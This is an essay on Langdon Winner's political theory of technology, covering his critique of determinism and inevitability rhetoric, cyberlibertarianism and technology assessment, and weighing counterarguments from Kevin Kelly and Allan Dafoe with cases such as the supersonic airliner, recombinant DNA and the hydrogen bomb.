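# Langdon Winner's critique of utopian, dystopian and inevitability rhetoric about technology

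## Langdon Winner and the idea of technology out of control

Langdon Winner (born 1944) is an American political theorist who treats technology as a matter of power and citizenship. He earned his three degrees in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, and taught at MIT and several other universities. In 1985 he moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, where he later held a chair in the humanities and social sciences. In *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, Bennett (2021) thinks the deepest influence on Winner was probably Sheldon Wolin, a theorist of radical democracy who taught him at Berkeley. Winner was also a rock critic, who wrote for *Rolling Stone* while working on his first book and dismissed Bruce Springsteen's *Born to Run* as a monument to orthodoxy. In 2020 the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its career award, the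 Bernal Prize. Gallagher (2020) reports in *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize* that he used the occasion to describe his lifelong goal as "fostering democratic perspectives" in the way people design and apply technologies.

That work includes a set of essays against inevitability rhetoric, meaning talk, hopeful or fearful, that presents a technological future as fixed, so that people can only adapt to it. His objection to such talk grew out of an earlier question about why technology so often seems to be out of control. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his interest in that question to a speech that the student leader Mario Savio gave on the steps of Berkeley's Sproul Hall in December 1964. Savio urged his listeners to put their bodies on the gears of "the machine", which included their own university, and make it stop. Winner says in his preface that people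 sometimes have to fight institutions they also feel considerable affection for, and he writes about technology in much the same spirit.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism combines the claim that inventions follow from earlier inventions along a course that nobody's wishes alter with the claim that society has to rearrange itself to suit whatever technology arrives. A person can hold one claim without the other. Someone might believe that governments and firms steer invention quite freely, and still believe that the steam engine, once built, was bound to produce factory towns.

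Winner spends most of his effort on the second claim. He writes that its strong form depends on two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition behind all its social patterns, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both outright, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that the bottom layer determined the other two. Winner considers this impossible to prove, because climate, geography, religion, markets and politics all act on a society at once, and nobody knows how to isolate the effect of any one. Societies also shape their tools, so Japanese and Italian technologies for roughly the same job will differ.

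Winner finds glib the view, held by many scholars, that a new device only gives society an option it is free to decline. His best evidence comes from the Skolt people of Sevettijärvi, in northern Finland, whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied. In the 1960s they began to herd reindeer by snowmobile instead of on skis and with dogsleds. They chose the snowmobile deliberately, because it was fast. It let them do the annual roundup in one operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept men and animals in close contact. The tame reindeer went wild, and after that only a group of snowmobiles could catch them. Fertility in the herds fell, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. Families who could not afford to buy and run snowmobiles sold their animals and stopped herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical.

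Nobody in Sevettijärvi chose that outcome. Winner concludes that making a choice differs from adapting to conditions created by an earlier choice, and that much of what people call choosing technology is adaptation. The case covers only one machine and one community, and Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone explained what happened, since individual herders differed a good deal in how well they coped. The case makes the open-door reply seem weak, though it does not resolve the problems with White's three layers.

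### What *Autonomous Technology* adds

Winner uses the term "autonomous technology" for the many versions he found of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. The physicist Werner Heisenberg compared the spread of technical civilisation to a biological process beyond human direction. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned that people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi state. Winner rejects the excuse, but he is struck that Speer's readers found it intelligible.

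Winner says at the outset that the idea of technology out of control is "patently bizarre" if taken literally, since machines have no purposes. He also quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the Pentagon, who objects that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of captive humanity distracts from finding out who is in charge. Winner concedes that this makes a great deal of sense. He pursues the idea anyway because so many level-headed people have reported the same experience, which might be a symptom of something real. So he looks for ordinary processes that would produce it. He replaces determinism, a single doctrine that had to be accepted or rejected whole, with several smaller mechanisms that a reader can check against cases.

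Winner describes **technological drift** as unintended change produced by many innovations whose combined effects nobody foresaw. His example is the American city, where planners and engineers carried out one rational scheme after another and got results that none of them wanted. Drift is especially difficult for democratic politics. The pluralist theory of American government assumes that people notice their interests, organise around them and bargain. But people whom a new technology will harm often find out only once the harm is well established, when they can ask for little except compensation.

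Winner agrees with thinkers from the Athenian poet Solon to Hannah Arendt that no one can know everything an action will set off, so some surprises are unavoidable. But the world is not too complex, he observes, for people to have noticed noise rising in cities and limited it before it became a danger to health. He explains such lapses by arguing that people in modern societies half want to be surprised. They have learned that a new technology usually does more than its makers intended, so they count on the welcome extras and put up with the unwelcome ones for the sake of progress. If this is determinism at all, he says, it is a "voluntary determinism".

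The **technological imperative** is the need to supply whatever a technology requires before it will work. A car is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and roads, and each of these has its own requirements. Some requirements are social. Winner cites the economist W. W. Rostow, who held that modernisation requires the warm family ties of traditional society to give way, to some degree, to impersonal judgements of how well people do specialised jobs. The imperative follows from ordinary practical reasoning, since anyone who wants an end and has chosen a means to it must also provide what that means requires.

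The necessity holds only as long as people want the end, but in practice they come to depend on it. Once the basic activities of a household run on electricity, a person who objects to building power plants sounds malicious or mad, and an engineering requirement has become a moral one. Winner compares having a technology to having a child, because the first decision commits people to a long series of later ones, most of which they did not foresee.

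**Reverse adaptation**, the third mechanism, is the adjustment of human ends to fit the available technical means, rather than the usual idea of choosing a tool to suit a purpose. Winner's clearest example is mass testing in American schools. Schools adopted computer-scored examinations to measure education, but the examinations could measure only what a student could express by filling in squares with a pencil. Teachers and pupils learned how to do well on them and spent their time on that, so schools ended up teaching what the tests could measure. Writing suffered, and an official of the testing organisation admitted that teachers would not require it of their students unless the College Board tested it.

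Winner thinks large organisations do the same with public goals. After the Moon landings, NASA had a huge body of skilled people and equipment but no comparable task, and it proposed a space shuttle, missions to the planets and colonies in space. Winner thinks the same argument lay behind all these proposals, that the country must not break up the team. He may be right, but he does not weigh the projects on their merits, and an agency that needs a mission can still propose a good one. The testing case is stronger evidence because the original purpose visibly shrank there.

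### Human neglect

Winner's language in this part of the book sometimes comes close to the idea he is examining, as when he writes of systems that seek missions and decide to control their markets. But he warns that by "system" he means a large arrangement with human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking", and he discusses those human beings when he turns to causes. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, his main source for the theme, had described technique as augmenting itself. Winner answers that this supposedly mysterious process is the daily work of thousands of scientists and engineers, whom the public supports out of some of its most cherished beliefs. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had doubted the project while the design was poor, but he said the workable design found in 1951 was "technically so sweet" that one could not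 argue about it. In this account, the project advanced because scientists stopped questioning it, rather than through any will of the bomb's own.

In every mechanism he describes, Winner finds both a real process and a tendency among people to let it run. He adds, a little drily, that if a reader sends him a list of truly voluntary technical changes, he will send back a list in agreement. He accepts that people control some things, but wants to know why they so often stop doing so.

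Winner's parable for this is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He insists on reading the novel, which has no criminal brain or crazed assistant, rather than relying on the films. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs out of the laboratory. The creature, still harmless, tries to speak to him and then has to find its own way in a world to which nobody has introduced it. They do not meet again for more than two years, and by then people have died. Winner takes the lesson to be about "an unfinished creation", left without care. He also notices that two opposite beliefs blinded Victor in turn. Victor was first sure that he would make something perfect, then that he had made a disaster about which nothing could be done, and neither belief gave him a reason to stay and look after the creature.

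### Politics in things, and sleepwalking

The 1977 book ends by comparing technology to legislation, because technical arrangements, like laws, set the terms on which people live together. Winner made the comparison concrete in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", his contribution to Baker, Brooks and colleagues' *Modern Technology* (1980), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He argues that some designs settle questions a community might otherwise have debated. In his best-known example, the New York planner Robert Moses built overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, and so kept poor and black people, who relied on public transport, away from the park at Jones Beach. Scholars dispute the history behind this example. Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* calls it counterfactual, and Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* calls it complex. Winner's argument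 doesn't depend on Moses, though. The University of California's mechanical tomato harvester cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had gone, though nobody had plotted against small farmers. Other technologies require or favour a form of authority whatever their designers want. An atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command under any government, while solar power, according to its advocates, is merely more compatible with local control. Winner adds that people have by far the widest choice when a technology is new, before money, equipment and habit have fixed it in place.

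Early choices about a technology therefore matter a great deal, yet people seldom notice making them. Winner calls this technological somnambulism, meaning that people sleepwalk through technical changes that remake how they live. He had used the word "somnambulism" in 1977, when he described his contemporaries as if they were American founders who slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787 and never said a word. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) contrasts somnambulism with determinism, which he finds "much too strong" because it does little justice to the genuine choices that arise along the way.

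Winner attributes the sleep to faith in progress and to a habit of dividing technology into making, which is the engineers' business, and using, which seems too simple to think about because a person just picks up a tool, uses it and puts it down. On this view a tool is neutral, and the only questions are whether it works, whether it pays and whether someone uses it well. This leaves out effects like those of television. Hardly anyone who brought a set home meant it to be the family babysitter, and a forecast in the 1930s of seven hours' viewing a day would have seemed absurd, yet by the 1980s surveys reported that figure for Americans. Winner allows that anyone can switch a set off, but says this cannot undo television's effects on conversation, schooling and how people spend their evenings.

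Winner's idea that people sleepwalk through technological change is persuasive as an account of the public, but it fits the builders less well. In Winner's own telling, Robert Moses acted deliberately, as do most firms with a product to sell. Winner pointed out in 1980 that people come to such decisions with unequal power and awareness, so the public may be unthinkingly accepting choices that others made on purpose.

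Winner pays close attention to the words people use to discuss technology. Social scientists had tried to make people more aware of technology's effects through technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely social effects, meant to inform public decisions about it. Winner objects to the vocabulary of "impacts" that came with it. Researchers who use it treat the technology as a cause that has already happened or is sure to, which leaves them only to measure what it does to people. Forecasters make the same assumption about the future, as in his example: "Computerization will bring about a revolution in the way we educate our children." The sentence leaves out the people who buy the computers, rewrite the lessons or have the power to refuse. Parents and teachers who accept it as a description of their situation can only discuss how to adjust.

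## Winner's argument against prophecies of a fixed future

Winner thinks that forecasts about technology, unlike weather forecasts, affect what they predict, because the people who hear them are among those who could have decided otherwise. He made this argument most concisely in a short column, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), when the coming millennium had prompted a wave of books and articles about the future.

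Winner argues that writers who describe technical change as a force or a law can help bring about the future they predict. Readers who believe them conclude that it makes no sense to fight the inevitable, and they stop taking part in decisions about technology in their schools, clinics, workplaces and homes. Engineers, corporate planners and others with a stake in the result keep making those decisions. What they build, with little opposition, looks much like what the writers predicted, so the prediction seems to have been right. Winner calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a trend that nobody expects to escape will probably turn out to be one that nobody does.

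Winner criticizes the economist Lester Thurow, who in *The Future of Capitalism* called technological change a "tectonic force" that people must obey and can never master. Thurow advised reading such forces and taking the most advantageous position. Kevin Kelly, an editor at the technology magazine *Wired*, offered twelve "laws" of the digital era that he said were reordering everyone's lives. This vocabulary suits geology and physics, where continental plates move regardless of what people believe. Winner replies that technologies develop through people's negotiations, fights and choices. Household refrigerators, for instance, could have burned natural gas, but they use electric motors because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago.

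The refrigerator example supports only part of the argument. If Winner has the history right (he gives it one sentence), an arrangement that now looks natural once had a rival, the gas refrigerator, which an industry pushed aside. But nobody in his story gives up on gas refrigerators because an expert has declared them doomed. To argue that belief in a fixed future leads people to withdraw, he relies on his impression that large parts of the public "apparently" think inventions pour out of a volcano and harden into new ways of living, and he offers no survey or experiment.

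Winner also claims more than his argument requires when he writes that nothing in technological change is historically necessary. This is hard to reconcile with his own account, twenty years earlier, of how a car requires fuel and roads once people want to drive. A prophecy can be self-fulfilling as long as some of the outcome is still open when it is made and its listeners could affect that outcome.

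Winner thinks the motives of those who prophesy a fixed future are obvious. Like ancient soothsayers, they can claim special knowledge, and they earn lecture fees and book contracts. Their listeners get the comfort of believing that the future is already scripted and that they can find agreeable parts in it if they scramble fast enough. This explanation of the prophecies' appeal may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether a given prediction is correct.

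Winner says historians and sociologists of technology now find the idea of inevitability laughable, and others did share his skepticism. The New School in New York held a conference on technology and culture in January 1997, and *Social Research* published the papers that autumn. Arien Mack, the issue's editor, warned in *Technology and the Rest of Culture* that people who treat technology as separate from culture will go on crediting it with agency and autonomy, which will have moral and political consequences that nobody intended. Another contributor remarked that machines do not arrive unbidden as meteors do. In *The emergence of a hazardous concept*, Leo Marx (1997) thought the word "technology" was part of the problem because it is so abstract and sounds so neutral.

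Winner's essay in that issue was "Technology Today: Utopia or Dystopia?". An unsigned summary in the journal, very probably of this essay, says the conventional view of technology and human well-being lacks any notion of technical development as a social, cultural and political process. It also says that any substantial innovation changes some of the roles, rules and relationships by which people live together. If so, a prediction about a technology is partly a prediction about which new rules people will tolerate.

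### Fear without a remedy

Winner's argument covers frightening predictions as well as hopeful ones. His example is "No Place to Hide", a *Forbes* report by Ann Marsh on devices that track people's movements. Marsh feared that new information systems might bring on Orwell's *1984* and make everyone a slave of the state. Yet instead of demanding privacy laws, she concluded that the thing was practically here and that the chips should fall where they may. This left her readers with as little to do about it as a hopeful prediction would. Winner saw a milder form of this in the weekly news magazines, which told readers how to protect their own data but assumed that no systematic remedy was possible.

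That doesn't rule out warnings, and Winner had issued one about the same danger well before the *Forbes* report. Winner (1984), in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, pointed out that electronic mail, banking and shopping leave "digitized footprints" that organisations can match and correlate. People who knew that data banks could track everything they did might decide that passivity was safest, and even take pride in doing nothing that a computer would flag. But he made the warning conditional with the phrase "Unless preventive steps are taken", which gives readers a reason to act.

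Winner sometimes used the language of inevitability himself, even in the article that criticised it. In a sidebar about the Walkman and video games, he wrote of "what may be an inevitable progression" towards machines that reach the innermost recesses of the soul.

A warning also has to come in time. In his 2020 Bernal Prize speech, published as *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021), Winner praised Shoshana Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism* as an analysis of the power of digital platforms, but asked why she had not spoken up while people could still limit that power. He imagined her driving a sound truck around Boston and Cambridge, telling people to organise. This is a little unfair, since Zuboff spent more than a decade working out what the platforms were doing and could hardly have raised the alarm before she understood it.

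### The computer revolution

The 1984 article is mainly about hope. Its epigraph comes from *The Fifth Generation*, a book on artificial intelligence by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who promised "revolution, transformation and salvation" from powerful personal computers. Winner took the word "salvation" seriously. He coined "mythinformation" for the almost religious conviction that spreading computers and electronic information will automatically produce a better world. He objected to the assumption that this would happen automatically.

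Earlier technologies had inspired similar promises. In 1842 J. A. Etzler undertook to show how machinery and the powers of nature could create a paradise within ten years, with everything desirable available to everyone without labour or pay. In 1924 another writer, Joseph K. Hart, expected electric power to undo the centralisation that steam had brought. A bad record is a reason for suspicion, but the next prophet could always be the lucky one, so Winner also examined the reasoning. He found four assumptions behind the computer revolution:

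1. People are short of information.
2. Information is knowledge.
3. Knowledge is power.
4. Wider access to information strengthens democracy and evens out social power.

Winner rejects the first two claims together because they confuse a supply of information with the educated ability to use it. The US Army was turning away a fairly high percentage of recruits because they could not read military manuals, and more data would not have helped them. If supply were the problem, Winner says, the obvious remedy would be more libraries, but computer enthusiasts were not known for demanding them. Nor does knowledge always bring power. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop, but in politics people often know what is happening to them and can do nothing about it. Democracy rests on the recognition that the people as a whole are capable of governing themselves and have a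 rightful claim to do so. Someone who receives bulletins at a console and sends back an instant response isn't doing what citizens do when they meet, argue and settle on a course of action.

Enthusiasts replied that cheap computers would let ordinary people counter large organisations. Winner compared this with the old revolutionary faith in handing out firearms. The defeat of the Paris Commune in 1871 showed that the larger and better-equipped side usually wins anyway. He wrote that a personal computer makes its owner no more a match for the National Security Agency than a hang glider makes someone a match for the US Air Force. He expected the main gains to go to transnational companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the military. He cited empirical studies by James Danziger and colleagues, which found that powerful groups usually adapted computers to keep control. His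 best guess was that any computer revolution would have "a distinctly conservative character".

Winner also makes a forecast, but he does not treat it as fixed. He grants that a computerised society could become more equal and democratic if people made a concerted effort to remove the obstacles. Computer enthusiasts seldom proposed such an effort and instead expected a good society to emerge as a by-product of selling enough machines. Winner concludes that the influence on the computer revolution at the time was the familiar "absent mind", rather than the artificial intelligence that some observers thought would guide it.

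In *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship*, Winner (2005) looked at how things had turned out two decades later. He conceded that hopes for internet democracy were more plausible than earlier hopes for technologies such as nuclear power, and he saw considerable promise in the local meetings that grew out of Howard Dean's presidential campaign. But the internet had done little for voter turnout. Meanwhile, political parties were using computers in a way that hardly anyone had advertised. Their software could predict votes down to particular street intersections, and they used it to redraw congressional districts until fewer than 40 of the 435 House seats were competitive. Winner gives no earlier figure for comparison and admits that gerrymandering is as old as the American Revolution, so it is hard to tell how much the software added.

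### Cyberlibertarianism

By the 1990s the prophecy had become part of a political programme that Winner named cyberlibertarianism, the belief that digital networks and free markets would bring freedom and democracy without political steering. In a 1997 keynote at a computer ethics conference in Rotterdam, he defined it as a combination of "ecstatic enthusiasm" for electronic ways of living and "radical, right wing libertarian ideas" about freedom, economics and politics (quoted in Vagle 2025, *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously*). Winner found four elements in it: technological determinism, radical individualism, free-market economics and the expectation that all this would somehow produce harmonious, democratic communities.

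The cyberlibertarians' determinism was frantic. Winner sums up the mood in a passage that Duggan reproduces in *The Intolerable Hypocrisy of Cyberlibertarianism*: "There is no time to pause, reflect or ask for more influence". In their view, those who adapt fast enough become the champions of the new millennium and the rest are left behind. This complicates Winner's 1998 column, where he compared the public to Rip Van Winkle, who slept through the changes. The citizen the cyberlibertarians had in mind is awake, but too busy catching up to ask whether the direction is a good one.

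Winner's main example was a 1994 manifesto, the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", sponsored by a foundation that the Republican politician Newt Gingrich and his associates had created. Fernhout (2010), in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, reposted the part of Winner's essay that traces the manifesto's reasoning. The manifesto says that the people, not the government, own cyberspace. It then treats ownership by the people as private ownership, and the private owners turn out to be large communications companies. Its authors praise competition but object to making cable and telephone companies compete with each other, a policy they call "socially elitist". Winner objects that they gave enormous firms rights that make sense for individuals.

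The manifesto also shows considerable concern about competition policy for cable companies, though there would be little reason for that concern if digital technology were bound to produce the new society. The policy mattered because the network the manifesto called for depended on what the government did next.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Winner's 2005 essay traces one such decision from the talk that preceded it to the effects he blames on it. During the 1980s and 1990s he argued, "to anybody that would listen", that networked computing was about to alter many institutions and that the whole society should discuss where to steer it. If practices were changing anyway, he reasoned, people could use the moment to address some of the existing inequality and injustice.

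In Winner's paraphrase, people in Silicon Valley answered him that computers and the internet were inherently democratic and needed no guidance. They said that public debate and citizen education were unnecessary, that more government involvement would be a mistake, and that people should let the market work.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened federal control over who could own and run electronic communications. Winner reports that Esther Dyson, George Gilder and Alvin Toffler, whom he counts among the leading cyberlibertarians, praised the law largely because it promised cheap broadband, and with it more freedom and democracy. He notes that many households now "have broadband", but argues that the law's immediate effect was to concentrate newspapers, radio and television in the hands of a few media giants and drastically narrow the range of political opinion that most people hear.

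Winner gives no figures for his claim about concentration. His 1997 essay lists Disney's merger with ABC among the signs of concentrated control, but the two companies had announced that deal in 1995, before the Act, so the Act may have sped up a process already under way. The prophets were also less united behind the Act than Winner's account suggests. John Perry Barlow's "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", probably the most famous cyberlibertarian text, was an angry response to it, as Duggan mentions.

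The case also doesn't quite match his theory. A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people believe it. Here the prophets foretold that power would spread to ordinary people, but on Winner's own evidence it collected in a few large firms. If he is right, the prophecy made public debate look pointless while Congress was deciding the rules. That seems a more serious charge than the one in the column, and easier to check, because an investigator can look up who took part in drafting a law.

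### Design, participation and the Office of Technology Assessment

Winner (2002), in *Design as an Arena of Choice*, objects to the phrase "This is where the technology is headed" because it suggests that nobody can usefully intervene. He prefers to talk about design, since designers have purposes and could have chosen differently. The US government's lawsuit against Microsoft was largely a power struggle over the features of Windows, and badly designed voting equipment may have decided the presidential election of 2000. Citizens can ask what any designed thing is for and who stands to gain or lose from it.

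Designers can avoid those questions too. Winner makes fun of an MIT Media Lab name tag that shows two people how much they have in common, and he gets nervous when colleagues have students build a comfortable chair out of cardboard. He also notes that "innovation" has replaced "progress" as the favoured word, perhaps because people no longer believe that everyone benefits, but that it still suggests destiny. In *The ideology of "innovation"*, Winner (2014) later gave an example of the harm this can do. Bill Gates had said in 2010 that the world must "innovate to zero" carbon emissions. Winner answered that a stiff carbon tax or lower speed limits would cut emissions at once, and that waiting decades for breakthroughs was a strategy of delay.

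Treating technology as a matter of design returns choice to designers first, and Winner's 2002 essay mainly addresses engineers and social scientists. In 2005 he proposed including much more of the public, much earlier, in shaping new technologies, beginning with those that taxpayers support and governments regulate. He would not leave the job to promoters, who have a conflict of interest, or to elected officials alone, because they are too often beholden to private interests. He presents this as a start, and probably not the most important remedy for the problems of American politics. He doesn't resolve here a difficulty raised by his own account of technological drift. Public meetings could change the most early on, when the people at risk would be least aware that they should attend.

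The United States once had an institution that might have grown into something of the kind. In 1969 the national academies of science and engineering published reports calling for technology assessment, and in 1972 Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it. In Winner's telling, the office had a small staff and a modest budget, and supported hundreds of studies over two decades on subjects such as energy, computing and transport. Winner distrusted the assessors' language of "impacts" and found the office rather technocratic. He and others urged it to include ordinary citizens in its research and debates, but the proposal made little progress. At a one-day meeting on the privacy of computer data, researchers sat at a rectangle of tables, surrounded by observers, many of them from business firms. As he remembers it, the general feeling among observers at such meetings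 was that assessment was fine as long as Congress did not limit anyone's plans for making money.

After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, Gingrich became Speaker of the House, and one of his first steps was to end the office's funding. It closed in 1995. Winner admits that it was "never especially consequential", but he thinks Gingrich and his allies wanted to prevent what it might have led to, a public that expected a say in such matters. Whether or not that was their motive, they had just won an election and chose to close the office. Winner's argument against fatalism has rather little to offer against them, because they were not fatalists.

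Similar offices survived in several European countries, and Winner hypothesises that this is because those countries have stronger traditions of social democracy. In his 2020 speech he suggested reviving the American office with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. The councils, whose members might be chosen by lot, would do research and organise public debates. Winner added a postscript a year later, when Joe Biden was president, saying that his hopes for combining democratic deliberation with the shaping of technology seemed more remote than ever.

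## The case that some technological futures are forced

Winner's 1998 claim that nothing in technological change is historically necessary faces two serious objections. One is that inventions appear once the knowledge and tools they depend on exist, whoever is working on them. The other is that competition then forces societies to adopt the most powerful inventions, whatever their citizens prefer.

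### Inventions that arrive more than once

Kevin Kelly, whose "laws" of the digital era Winner had criticised, defended inevitability at length in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009). He holds that once the supporting technologies for an invention exist, somebody will make it, even if a particular inventor fails. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876, and at least three other people had already built working models. Kelly cites a history of the electric light that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.

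Inventors copy each other, so Kelly looks for cases where they could not. During the Second World War, secrecy separated six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, but all six worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Kelly also compared the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions appeared in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia together with Australia. The sequences had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Kelly says some of that order arises because one invention depends on another, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade.

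Kelly's statistical evidence supports his case less than he thinks. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and found that the number of discoverers per case followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly infers that individual discoverers are largely replaceable. But in a Poisson distribution with an average of μ discoverers per possible discovery, a share e^−μ of possible discoveries has no discoverer. If the average is one, that share is about 37 per cent.

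Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries can't show how often ideas in general are discovered more than once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that count ordinary ideas as well as celebrated ones. One of the best concerns structural biology, where researchers deposit a protein's structure in a shared database before they publish it, so there is a record when two teams work on the same protein. About 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one discoverer. Clancy then supposes that someone abandons an idea and that each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance of another person publishing it. On these assumptions, the idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished for twenty years, with a probability of 67 per cent at the lower rate (0.98²⁰) and 54 per cent at the higher (0.97²⁰).

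But ideas that look important beforehand attract many more people. If the yearly chance rises to 10 per cent, Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that major ideas are robust but minor ones are not. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) supports the claim about major ideas. Potter examined about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found multiple efforts behind 105 of them, counting workable earlier descriptions as efforts. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

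This is good evidence that stopping one inventor seldom stops an important invention. But Potter's list includes only inventions that people went on to build and use, and omits feasible ones that nobody pursued, so it is poor evidence about whether a society can turn one down.

Kelly also concedes that not every team that makes a discovery goes on to develop it. Only two of the six nuclear teams used the formula in experiments, and one of those built the bomb. Two German physicists in a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor shortly after Bell Labs did, but Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory. Kelly thinks the particular form an invention takes is open to choice, and that this form often matters more to people than the part that was bound to happen. He could accept Winner's story about gas and electric refrigerators and add only that kitchens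 would have had some kind of refrigerator either way. Since Winner cares mostly about forms and who gains from them, he and Kelly disagree less than their vocabulary suggests.

### Competition between societies

In "On Technological Determinism" (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe makes an argument that is harder to answer. He complains that scholars mostly use "determinism" to dismiss claims without examining them. He wants to defend the idea by supplying a mechanism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Dafoe argues that economic and military competition constrains technology and society to develop together along deterministic paths.

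The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt and how they organise themselves to use them, and some combinations make a society richer or better at war. A society that declines these combinations may lose territory or trade to one that accepted them, or it may see the danger and imitate its rival. Over time the surviving societies come to resemble one another, though each may have decided freely and for its own reasons. Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and made the policy untenable. Within a few decades a new government had built railways, a conscript army and a modern navy.

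Winner's remedy for fatalism does little to answer Dafoe's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being a fatalist. A minister who dismisses all prophecies about technology still has to consider the other country's navy. The argument also doesn't require technology to have a will or direction of its own, which was the part of the idea that Winner found bizarre.

Dafoe argues that this view and that of the historians who find choice and conflict everywhere can both be right under different conditions. The most prominent of these is scale. A historian who spends years on one company's records will find engineers arguing over designs that could have turned out differently, while someone comparing dozens of states over two centuries will notice that nearly all of them acquired railways.

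The theory can become circular, though. If the only evidence that a technology was powerful is that it spread, then powerful technologies spread by definition, so a fair test has to identify the advantage first. Selection also requires a penalty severe enough to matter. Countries have run expensive armies and inefficient industries for generations without disappearing, so competition leaves considerable room in which Winner's citizens could still make decisions.

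### Three attempts at restraint

The American supersonic airliner seemed at the time to fit Dafoe's theory. President Kennedy committed the government to the project in 1963, when Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and supporters warned that foreign manufacturers would take the market if the United States hesitated. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971. Concorde went into service in 1976, but only British Airways and Air France operated it regularly, and they retired it in 2003. The Soviet rival carried passengers for less than a year. Supporters who had said the United States had to compete were wrong, because there was hardly any advantage to lose. This outcome is consistent with Dafoe's theory, since competition doesn't favor an aircraft that loses money. But members of Congress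 could not have known the outcome when they voted in 1971, and the supporters who told them the aircraft was necessary were guessing.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, was far more valuable. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments, including some that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, even though they were competing hard for discoveries. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year.

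Ordinary citizens had a part in this too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier genetic engineering research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents, most of whom had no scientific training. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. Winner later proposed something similar for the whole country. But although biologists and citizens changed the pace and rules of the research, they did not prevent the development of genetic engineering.

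Restraint failed altogether with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against developing the new weapon. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought instruments would very probably detect a violator's test. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to continue. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could make such a bomb, and they said yes. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device nine months later.

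Winner attributed the project's progress to the "technically sweet" design that silenced Oppenheimer's doubts. But Truman gave his order about a year before anyone had that design, so fear of a rival explains the decision better. It is less clear whether that fear left him any choice. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His testimony is strong because he was in a position to know, but Washington never proposed the pledge, so the one test that might have settled the matter did not take place.

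Whether each party stopped seems to have depended on what it would lose by stopping alone and whether it could trust others to stop too. Congress risked losing a share of a doubtful market. The biologists belonged to a small profession, knew one another's laboratories and expected to be back at work soon. Truman did not trust the Soviet government and feared a military disadvantage that the United States might never overcome. Those conditions can change. Although the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals and kept their hydrogen bombs, they and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each side could detect the other's explosions.

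### Whether Winner contradicts himself

Winner described forces similar to those Dafoe describes long before he denied that anything in technological change is necessary. These were technological drift, technical imperatives and the strict chain of command that an atom bomb requires.

The imperatives and the chain of command can be reconciled with the later claim because they are conditional. Perhaps any country that has atom bombs must also have a strict chain of command. That does not make the chain of command itself necessary, because the country might have had no bombs. Winner could therefore say that whether to meet each condition remains a choice, at least early on.

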